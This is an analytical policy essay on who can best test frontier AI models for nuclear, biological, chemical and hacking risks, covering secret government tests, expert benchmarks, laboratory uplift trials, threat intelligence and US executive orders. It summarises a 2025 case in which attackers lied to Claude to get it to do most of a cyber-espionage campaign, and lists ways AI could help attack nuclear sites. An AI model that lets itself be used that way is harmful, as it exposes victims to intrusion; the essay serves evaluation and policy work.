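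The experiment also supports the opposite conclusion. The participants had doctorates in physics and worked on the problem for years. A model would be dangerous if it could bring less qualified people to the same point, or get qualified people there in months. Measuring that uplift requires testing the model, because it can't be inferred from what is in textbooks. The physicists also needed the laboratory to tell them whether their design was any good, because the people who could judge it were the ones with access to the secrets. Testers of AI models need the same help to judge a model's answers.

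A model may also go beyond what has been published by combining scattered facts. Under the government's classification rules, a collection of facts can be secret even if each one is public. People without clearances can't tell when a model's answer contains such a collection.

The more serious objection is that no amount of advice will produce a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are extremely hard to make and which governments guard closely. The Frontier Model Forum reached the same view as Anthropic after workshops in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research organisation. It concluded that an attacker's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that it may make more sense to strengthen security at nuclear sites than to focus on what AI models can do.

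How much this weakens the case for testing depends on who the attacker is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 1,000 terrorist groups that want a bomb gets the material, and that one in ten of those could produce a working design. The chance of success is then 1 in 10,000. If a model doubles the chance of a working design, the overall chance rises to 1 in 5,000. That is still small, and better guards at nuclear sites could reduce it by more than the model raised it. A state with its own enrichment plants already has the material or can make it, so knowledge may be most of what it lacks. This comparison suggests that secret testing is more useful against the spread of weapons to new states than against terrorism.

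The two obstacles are also connected, because a model might help somebody get the material. The Forum's workshops concentrated on this possibility. The experts who took part considered two outcomes the most severe: theft of material that could go into a nuclear device, and sabotage of a nuclear site that releases radiation. They identified three ways in which AI might help, at least in theory:

- gathering scattered public information about a site and inferring its weak points
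- planning an attack and comparing different versions of it
- deceiving staff with convincing false messages, or finding insiders who might help.

Nuclear operators have long published a lot of information about their sites. The Frontier Model Forum suggested that this openness carried less risk when people had to request documents and read them by hand. A model can collect and compare them in minutes.

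Companies can do more of the work on the security of civilian sites themselves. The Forum chose this topic partly because research on weapons design would have required highly classified information. It hopes to develop tests that use no sensitive material, but these will also be incomplete, because many details of how sites are protected are sensitive or secret. The Forum acknowledged that without realistic information about threats and weaknesses, developers will struggle to design good tests or decide which results should worry them. Governments have an advantage here, but not an exclusive one, because plant operators, some of which are private companies, know the same details.

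### Checking results that nobody may see

The NNSA's findings are almost impossible for outsiders to verify. Mingyan Liu raised the same objection to the National Security Agency's secret tests of hacking ability. The objection is stronger for nuclear weapons, because outsiders can't build their own tests as they can for hacking. The NNSA also has interests besides safety, since the Department of Energy hopes AI will speed up the design and manufacture of American weapons.

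Secret tests can still be checked in some ways. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have long reviewed each other's work on nuclear explosives. The government could ask one of them to repeat the other's tests of a model without seeing the results first. Members of Congress and inspectors with the right clearances could compare the two sets of findings. Everyone involved would still work for the government or depend on its funding, but a second team would probably catch ordinary errors.

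The NNSA could also publish details such as which models it had tested, how long the testers had, and whether they had a version without safeguards. These details would not reveal any weapons information. Scores are harder to publish safely, because if the agency announced that one company's model was much better at weapons design than another's, it would be telling would-be bomb makers which one to use.

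An open test could partly substitute for the secret one. Outside scientists would write questions on unclassified nuclear engineering in the same format as the secret questions, and the NNSA would give both sets to each new model. The agency could then announce whether models that did better on the open questions also did better on the secret ones. If they did, developers and academics could use the open test as a rough early warning between government evaluations. The NNSA would still need to repeat the comparison regularly, because a new model might improve at one kind of question and not the other.

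## Biological and chemical risks: a shared field

Governments have no monopoly on knowledge of dangerous biology or chemistry. American law has no biological version of Restricted Data, so a scientist's discovery of how to make a pathogen more dangerous isn't automatically classified. Anyone can read most of the relevant research in journals, and developers, universities and private firms all test AI models on it. The Department of Energy leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear risks, but for chemical and biological threats it only coordinates assessments across the government.

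The claim that governments have an advantage in testing is therefore hardest to defend in biology and chemistry. A government's role in a piece of work may be exclusive, comparative or replaceable. A replaceable role is one that somebody else could fill about as well at a similar cost.

### What a government can add

| Asset | Who else has it in the United States |
| --- | --- |
| Secret assessments of foreign weapons programmes | Nobody, apart from contractors with security clearances |
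| Laboratories with the highest level of containment | Some universities and a private research institute in Texas |
| Permission to hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins | Universities and companies that register with the government and pass its checks |
| Specialists who know which steps defeat most attempts | Universities, contractors and any developer that hires them |

In this field, only the secret assessments are exclusive to governments. They matter because attackers need different kinds of help. An amateur may need a model to explain what every trained biologist knows. A state programme already has trained staff, so the danger is that a model helps them solve a problem that has stopped them for years. Only officials who know what that problem is can test a model on it. The public can't tell how many such problems exist, so it is hard to say how much this advantage is worth.

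High-containment laboratories are of limited help in testing whether a model's instructions work. The surest test is to follow the instructions, but doing so with a real pathogen could cause an accident. It could also look to other countries like a weapons programme, which the Biological Weapons Convention bans. Testers therefore tend to use harmless stand-ins, which need only an ordinary laboratory. People who have worked with real pathogens are still useful, because they can judge whether a stand-in is equally difficult to work with.

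People with biodefence experience move between employers. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, describes about 15 years in and around biodefence, first at a university, then at a company working for the US government, and now at a university again. AI developers can also hire people with that kind of career.

### Question sets

The simplest test is to ask a model and human experts the same questions. The UK AI Security Institute wrote two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model scored about 61% in biology, which is 60% higher than the biologists' score.

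Models did even better on questions about why an experiment had gone wrong. In biology, the experts scored 44% on these questions and the best models scored a little over 80%. In mid-2025, models also began to outperform experts on questions that included laboratory pictures. These results cover models released up to October 2025, so current ones probably do better.

The comparison with experts makes the models look somewhat better than they are. When the questions cover a whole science, most specialists have to answer many outside their own field, while a model has been trained on text from across the science. A model that outscores the average biologist may still know less about viruses than a virologist does.

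The institute also asked models to write complete instructions for laboratory procedures and graded the results from 1 to 10. A score below 5 meant the instructions lacked at least one essential component. Models first produced workable instructions in late 2024. The institute confirmed this by trying some of them in a laboratory, which people who test models for nuclear risks cannot do.

Models did less well at producing a complete design for a piece of DNA. They could find the parts they needed in online databases, but often failed to join them correctly.

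Scale AI and the US centre together produced DualChem, a chemistry benchmark. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that chemists wrote its 600 realistic questions, which could come from either a legitimate researcher or somebody planning harm. More than 30 models answered about 50% correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and about 48% with a model's help.

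That gain is large, but the helped group did only about as well as an average model working alone. The result shows that models outperformed these graduates in chemistry knowledge, but it provides little evidence of whether the graduates could have carried out the work.

Sehwag also found that models often identified a question as open to misuse and answered it anyway. The models' ratings of the risk's severity agreed only weakly with the experts'. Answering is not always a mistake, since refusing would also fail legitimate researchers. But a developer can't rely on a model to refuse the right questions if the model can't identify which ones are serious.

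The government contributed to DualChem where it had a comparative advantage. The US centre and government specialists advised on the scope and the categories of question, and Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject. Officials can name a category that worries them without explaining why, much as the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators. University chemists could also have drawn up a plausible list, but they would have known less about which categories deserved priority. Others could have done the rest of the work, and Fenkell said that Scale could easily build similar tests in other fields. Even so, the benchmark appeared 20 months after the two sides announced their partnership.

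The UK institute's question sets are also largely replaceable. Outside researchers used non-government biology benchmarks to choose models for a 2025 laboratory trial.

Question sets need some secrecy whoever writes them, because a model trained on the answers will score too high. Scale and the UK institute both keep their questions private, and neither needs a security classification to do so. Classification becomes necessary when a question would reveal sensitive information, such as the point at which a foreign programme failed. The developer then can't see which questions its model got right, which makes the problem harder to fix.

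### Expert red-teaming

An expert red-teamer questions the model at length, following up on vague answers and pointing out mistakes. This can draw out knowledge that a fixed list of questions would miss. The UK institute has used the method mostly to test safeguards. It warns that getting an answer from a model doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it, so somebody has to judge the content.

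An academic virologist can do that for most answers. The exceptions are answers that look complete but lack a step known only to people who have studied weapons programmes, and answers that include this step inconspicuously. An official with the right background may notice, and in those cases only government can do this part of the work. Thurnherr and colleagues made a similar exception for advanced biological weapons.

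As with nuclear weapons, the official can't tell the developer which sentence was dangerous without giving away the secret. The official can instead name a broader topic for the model to avoid, but then the model will also refuse some harmless questions.

### Trials with people in a laboratory

Knowing how to do an experiment is different from being able to do it. Uplift trials measure the second.

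*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial between June and August 2025 with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represented making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless, and the tasks did not combine into a usable procedure.

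The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models beforehand. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, which was the share of people who completed the three core tasks.

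| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among the 128 who attended enough sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks could easily have arisen by chance. None of the individual tasks showed a statistically significant difference either, though the difference for growing cells came close. That difference became significant when the researchers excluded people who had missed too many sessions. This evidence is weakened because the people who kept attending may differ between the groups, and because the researchers compared several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons.

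Other measures also favoured the models. People with access to them got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, and a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

The result makes a very large effect on novices unlikely, but the trial was so small that it could easily have missed a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a 90% chance would have needed nearly 900 people.

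The UK institute found a much larger effect on a similar subject when it asked people only to write the instructions. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a workable plan compared with those who used only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. The two studies differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the help AI gives with written plans may not carry over to laboratory work.

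One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, above any single model. Another is that the models were often wrong. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent bad advice. They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

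Better models will fix bad advice sooner than they make up for users' poor manual skills. So if bad advice was a large part of the problem, the finding from 2025 is weak evidence about the models available now.

The UK institute's own laboratory studies are more worrying, but it has published less about them. It reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Persistence could explain that link, because persistent people may do more of everything, including asking the model questions. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy model use and success at growing cells.

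### Who needs to run them?

Hong and colleagues ran their study with little help from government. The Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded it, and staff from six developers helped with design and operations. The models ran with their safety classifiers off, so governments are not the only outsiders who get this kind of access. An advisory board of specialists decided whether the results were safe to publish. The US government's visible contribution was a public stream of random numbers from NIST, which an independent statistician used to assign people to groups.

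The arrangement has a weakness because the Frontier Model Forum represents companies that would benefit from a reassuring result. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Registering the plan in advance and hiding group assignments from the assessors also made it hard for anyone to steer the outcome. Public funding would remove the conflict of interest more completely.

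Los Alamos National Laboratory has run trials with OpenAI on that basis. In 2024 the laboratory announced a plan to measure how well GPT-4o could help experts with safe, standard laboratory tasks. OpenAI said the work would include voice systems it had not yet released. In a later study, non-experts used AI to learn how to alter common bacteria to produce insulin. OpenAI provided the models and explained how they worked, while the laboratory designed the experiment and paid for it from its own research budget. The laboratory concluded that AI can improve novices' skills for both beneficial and malicious purposes.

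*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) probably describes the same study or a closely related one. The pilot compared Los Alamos employees using an AI reasoning model with others using only the internet. None had experience of this kind of laboratory work. Employees of a weapons laboratory may be better than most people at following technical instructions, so the results may not apply to novices in general.

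The experiment needed no secret information or special containment, so another partner could have done the government's part. OpenAI has also built a laboratory evaluation with Red Queen Bio, a private start-up, in which GPT-5 improved a standard procedure over several rounds of experiments. That evaluation measured the model's ability as a scientist, not how much it helps a novice, but it shows that a developer can find laboratory partners outside government.

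Secrecy is mostly a handicap in uplift trials. These trials need many ordinary participants, who don't have security clearances and will learn what the task was. A government could run a secret trial with cleared staff, but they would be a small and unusual group. It can use its secrets more easily before the trial, when the designers choose harmless tasks to stand in for dangerous ones.

### Common methods and larger trials

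The US centre has now turned to the method for uplift studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft guide to these studies, numbered SP 2400-801, on 24 November. Universities or the Frontier Model Forum could also write such a guide, but NIST's experience and neutrality give it a comparative advantage in getting rival developers to accept the same rules.

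A common method has to deal with the problems Hong and colleagues met. They greatly overestimated the success rate, as did the outside experts and forecasters they surveyed. A larger pilot might have warned them. Most of the difference between the groups appeared only when they counted steps as well as finished tasks. In addition, 40% of the people with access to models never showed one a picture of their work, and better-trained users might have got more help.

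Time is a harder problem, because the trial lasted eight weeks and its results appeared about six months later, while government testers may have only a few weeks with a model before its release. A trial of this kind is therefore too slow to inform the decision to release a model. Researchers can still use it to check quicker tests, for instance by seeing whether models that score higher on question sets also help people more in the laboratory. They can also ask each new model the questions that participants asked in the trial, which is much cheaper than repeating it.

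Larger trials would cost a lot. Hong and colleagues' participants spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory, and a trial with 900 people would take about 130,000 hours. Every developer would benefit from the result, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The Frontier Model Forum has partly overcome this problem by pooling its members' money. Governments have long paid for large medical trials because of the same problem, and they are well placed to pay for these trials too.

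Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Trained biologists can spot bad advice and already have the manual skills, so a model might help them more. An intelligence agency that knew which kind of person was more likely to attempt an attack could tell the studies' designers whom to recruit without showing them the evidence.

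## Threat intelligence and secret tests of hacking ability

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking or planning to attack, how, and why. States have gathered it for centuries, while AI developers began only recently. Developers can gather it because anyone who misuses a model on their servers leaves a record there. States and developers see different parts of the same attack, so they have more to gain from dividing the work here than in biology, where both can run much the same tests.

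### What each side sees

A developer can read what its users ask and what the model answers. It also has account details, such as payments and working hours, which help it link accounts that belong to the same group. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and about two thirds had used AI to build tools for attacks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the research.

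A high volume of messages can also expose a group. Some companies train their models on a rival model's answers, which is called distillation. A news report carried by WDEZ, an American radio station, said Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 850 per account. A person could hardly type that many, but a business's software might send them, so high volume is a reason to investigate but not proof.

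A state can draw on many more sources than a developer, which sees only what happens on its own service. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and collects signals from radar and weapons systems every day, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Police and intelligence services have informants. Victims report break-ins to the authorities, and prosecutors can get court orders for records from banks, phone companies and developers. The United States also exchanges intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand through the Five Eyes alliance.

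| Question about an attack | Developer | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the attacker ask the model to do? | Has the whole conversation | Usually has to get it from the developer |
| Did the break-in succeed? | Knows only what passed through the model | Can ask the victims, and may find the stolen data abroad |
| Who ordered it? | Infers this from the attacker's behaviour | May have an informant or an intercepted order |
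| Did the attacker use other companies' models too? | Rarely knows | Can ask every company |
| What if the attacker ran an open-weight model privately? | Sees nothing | Still has victims' reports and intercepted messages |

The difference matters most for attribution, or working out who is responsible. According to the same news report, Anthropic found a group attacking Ukrainian officials and diplomats using methods "consistent with" those of Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group based in Russia. That judgement is based on resemblance, and one group can imitate another. The American and British governments have gone further by publicly identifying Midnight Blizzard as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Governments can also respond to such findings with criminal charges or sanctions.

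Governments can also combine what several companies know. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cyber defence agency CISA jointly warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. The warning covered campaigns against American AI companies in general, whereas Anthropic could describe only those against Claude. Some of the evidence may well have come from the companies. Rival developers could pool such evidence themselves, so governments' advantage in combining it is comparative rather than exclusive.

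### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of a state-linked group using a frontier model to break into computer networks. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic concluded that the Chinese state sponsored the group. A handful of the attempts succeeded.

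Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. These people had lied to Claude about who they were and why they wanted the work done, which kept them hidden until the sustained activity triggered detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

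Anthropic could best detect how the group used AI, and only Anthropic could close the accounts. A victim might have noticed an intruder, but it would have seen only one of about 30 break-ins and might not have known that a model was doing most of the work. An intelligence agency watching the group might have known about the campaign, but it would probably have needed the records of Claude's use to measure how much of the work the model did.

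Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude. It found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams after the first break-ins, but only a government could have followed those teams or found out what they did with the stolen data. The report names the Chinese state but doesn't give the evidence, so readers can't judge how much a government's attribution would have added.

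An agency that already knew about the group might have warned Anthropic before any break-in succeeded. Anthropic didn't describe such a warning, or what the authorities contributed after it notified them. The case is therefore strong evidence of what a developer can find by itself, but not of what governments add.

A group whose accounts are closed could switch to an open-weight model, which leaves no records with a developer. As those models improve, threat intelligence will depend more on victims and governments.

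### What testers and developers can do with intelligence

Testers can use intelligence about real attackers to correct the design of a test. Suppose breaking into a practice network takes ten steps, and a model completes nine of them but always gets stuck on the same one. The model fails every time it works alone, but it may succeed every time if a person can step in for ten minutes, as the people behind the 2025 campaign could. A tester who didn't know how attackers divide the work between people and models would conclude that this model is safe.

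The attackers in that campaign also relied mostly on ordinary, widely available security software. The model let them work faster and on many targets at once, so a test only for new hacking methods would have missed the danger.

Testers also need to know which attackers' abilities to model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of real attacks involving Claude with a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. It found patterns that challenged the usual assumption that attackers are more dangerous if they are technically sophisticated or use a wider range of methods. In September Anthropic went further, concluding that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals, CyberScoop reported. If so, testing only whether a model helps experts would leave out a large group of attackers. Both findings come from one company's users, so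 agencies that see attacks involving other models, or no model, could check whether they hold more widely.

The simplest way for developers to use intelligence is to block hostile groups. An agency can share an internet address or a payment account that belongs to such a group, and the developer can check whether any of its customers use it.

Threat intelligence can also help a developer decide how well to guard its model weights, or trained parameters, against theft. Protection that would stop ordinary criminals may not stop a state's intelligence service, which might recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery. Defences against these attacks are expensive, and they slow research by making it harder for staff to work with the model. Without intelligence, a developer has to guess whether anyone is trying hard enough to steal the weights to justify the defences.

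### Why sharing is difficult

The secrecy that keeps threat assessments from a developer's engineers also limits warnings. Agencies often get around it by passing on only the part a company needs, as the NNSA did with its list of indicators. This works well for sharing an address to block but less well for designing a test, because a tester needs to understand why the attackers do what they do.

Even a warning without details can endanger its source. If a developer bans an account an hour after its owners discussed it on the phone, the owners may guess that somebody was listening. An agency may also prefer to leave an attacker's account open so that it can keep watching, while the developer wants to close it immediately.

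Privacy law restricts what companies can share with the government. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store people's messages from volunteering the contents to the government, except in cases such as life-threatening emergencies. It is unclear how fully the act covers conversations with an AI model. The NSA must also follow surveillance laws that protect Americans. These limits help protect innocent users, since a developer that reported every alarming conversation would also report those of novelists and security researchers.

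A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, may protect companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share qualifying information about cyber threats, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The law concerns attacks on computer systems, so it is of little help to a developer that wants to report a customer who seems to be planning a biological attack.

The law's future is also uncertain:

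- Congress has already let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).
- A short-term funding bill moved its expiry to 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.
- Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.
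- Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

Some sharing would still be legal after a lapse, but companies would be exposed to legal claims, and their lawyers would probably advise them to share less. A developer deciding whether to build a permanent reporting system has little reason to rely on a protection that Congress renews for a few months at a time.

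### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The NSA has exchanged information with companies for years. In 2024 one of its officials told a conference that its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center had played a key role in stopping foreign hackers from infiltrating critical infrastructure (The Washington Times, 2024). The agency also set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to develop good practice and evaluation methods for secure AI.

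On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave that centre a larger role in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The memorandum directs the defense secretary, the energy secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. This could include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reported that officials must also work with "willing private-sector companies" on ways to stop adversaries from stealing or copying frontier models. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may contain more detail.

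As far as the public can tell, NSPM-11 orders officials to offer help but doesn't require companies to accept it. It also doesn't change the law on privacy or clearances. Its value will depend on whether useful warnings reach developers in time, and the government has published nothing that would show whether they do.

The memorandum also aims to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff. The NSA may therefore warn a developer about spies, test its model and be its customer. These roles can support one another, since an agency that uses a model every day will learn its strengths. They can also conflict, because an agency that wants a model for its own hacking has a reason to welcome an ability it is supposed to treat as a danger.

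### What Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 provides

Three days before the memorandum, the president signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3, which covers frontier models, gave three officials 60 days to set up a secret test and a voluntary procedure for early access. They were the treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the NSA director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the director of CISA. The order's other sections deal mainly with strengthening computer defences, including a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

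Subsection (a) creates a "classified benchmarking process" to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials must also set a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and other defense officials. The commerce secretary, whose department runs the US centre, advises on the system's design but isn't among the people the director must consult about the threshold. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own result.

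Under the text's literal wording, the director sets the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) takes the text to mean that the director also decides which models meet the threshold. That is the natural way to run the system, since nobody else has that job.

Under subsection (b), developers can choose to do any of the following:

- ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model
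- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. A developer that planned to give its partners a model on 1 July could give the government access from 1 June. The order doesn't specify how long the partners should have the model before everyone else. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer the government three days and still be within the order's terms.

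Trump refused to sign an earlier draft that set the period at 90 days, saying he didn't want to hinder America's lead in AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases. The shorter period also gives testers less time to find out what a model can do.

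Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use Section 3 to demand a licence, but they keep any powers they have under other laws.

The NSA can still apply the label to a model whose developer refuses it access. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy organisation, objected that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark that companies can't see or contest. But the agency can't test an unreleased model that it doesn't have. A developer that stays out of the programme can therefore delay a verdict based on testing until release, when the NSA can use the model like any other customer. The agency would then be testing a version with its safeguards on, and might underestimate what the model can do.

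Under Section 3, the label depends on hacking ability alone, so a model that gave expert help with a biological weapon but was poor at hacking wouldn't qualify.

### The August 2026 framework

The White House announced that it had met the 1 August deadline but didn't disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Officials went through the framework with companies on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, according to Fortune (2026). The White House plans to show the details only to companies that take part.

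Most of what the public knows comes from people who were briefed at those meetings and spoke to the press. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose parameters the developer keeps private) with state-of-the-art abilities that poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, so it may cover more than hacking or may simply be loosely worded.

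During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Several agencies would take part. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the final product. Testing a late version gives a more accurate result but leaves less time to fix whatever the testers find.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. On the day officials told developers this, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, described open-source AI as "vital" and said the administration wanted the world to adopt American versions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Agencies can test open-weight models after release, as the British and American testers did with Kimi K3. But testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed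 one, because the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded or add safeguards to them.

It isn't clear how much anyone has used the framework. On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to frontier developers. Defense One noted that his remarks didn't establish that the programme was fully running or that any company had supplied a model through it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the remaining unknowns.

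The government influenced releases by other means before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a company that has seen this happen to a rival isn't really free to refuse. The think tank is left-leaning and often critical of Trump, but the sequence of events supports its point. Subsection (c) didn't prevent any of this, because export controls rest on other laws.

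### Would the NSA's benchmark be better than a public one?

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and defends American military ones, so it knows what real targets look like. Defense One reported that current and former officials had told the New York Times that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A university that probed foreign networks this way would probably be committing a crime. The NSA also knows of unpublished software flaws, which a model can't have memorised from the internet.

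The agency's knowledge of foreign hackers could help even more to set the threshold. Suppose a new model can do everything a hostile state's hackers can already do, but nothing more. It would add little to that state's ability but a great deal to a criminal gang's. Choosing a sensible threshold therefore requires knowing what each kind of attacker can do today, and agencies have better information on this than any developer.

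The advantage is still smaller than in nuclear testing, where only people with access to secrets can judge whether an answer is right. Scoring a hacking test takes little judgment, because the model either gets into the network or doesn't. Developers can also hire people who have worked for private security firms, breaking into clients' networks with permission. But they can't easily get the agency's knowledge of which tasks matter most.

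A classified benchmark also has drawbacks. Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, which makes it hard to prepare safeguards. The benchmark will also go out of date as defences and attackers change, and outsiders won't be able to tell when it has.

One way to find out whether the NSA's knowledge improves the test would be to check which benchmark better predicts what models do outside testing. Counting how often attackers use each model successfully could mislead, because attackers may choose a model for its popularity or low price. If a high score leads a developer to add strong safeguards, attackers may also switch to a weaker model, which would make an accurate benchmark look wrong.

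A controlled comparison would be fairer. The NSA could give every model the same new exercises on realistic networks, run by people who didn't know the models' earlier scores. It could then check whether its own benchmark or a public one better predicted the results. The agency could publish how strongly each benchmark's scores correlated with the results without revealing any tasks.

Even this would take time, because the agency would need to repeat the comparison over several generations of models. Suppose each benchmark puts 5 of 20 models above the threshold, and 4 of those models are the same. The results then differ for only two models, one above the threshold only on the NSA's test and the other only on the public test. A good result on those two could easily be luck. If the two benchmarks kept selecting the same models, the public one would be better for most purposes, because developers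 could run it long before handing anything over.

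## Comparing models from rival developers, and who sees the results

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes the model's test scores next to those of rival models. These scores could be a starting point for judging which models are the most capable, but the developer chooses the tests and has a stake in the comparison.

The choice of tests can greatly change how models compare. On the tests that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported, its open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The US centre, then called CAISI, ran its own tests in April 2026 and found that the model performed more like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). The centre got the same result as DeepSeek on one test that it repeated, a set of graduate-level science questions, so DeepSeek's scores weren't necessarily wrong. The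 results differed on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported. Two of these used tasks that weren't public, so the answers were unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

The way a tester sets up a model also affects its score. Models that carry out long tasks need a scaffold, which is software that lets them use tools and work in steps. The UK AI Security Institute raised one model's score on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points just by improving the scaffold. A developer will put that work into its own model but has little reason to do the same for a rival's.

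Developers also have trouble getting the right versions of their rivals' models, because companies don't normally show competitors unreleased models or give them copies with the safeguards off. In at least one partial exception, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models in the summer of 2025, with some safeguards relaxed, and published what they found. The exercise required both companies' consent and didn't include other developers' models.

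### What independent groups can already do

Some organisations outside government also compare models, and don't sell frontier models themselves. METR, a non-profit, measures how long tasks can get, in terms of the time a human expert would need, before a model fails at them half the time. Epoch AI, a research group, and Artificial Analysis, a company, each combine many benchmarks into one scale.

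The UK institute had tested more than 30 models over two years, but it still relied on two of these groups' data for one of the main findings in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. The report estimated that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. The lower figure came from Artificial Analysis's index and the higher one from METR's tasks.

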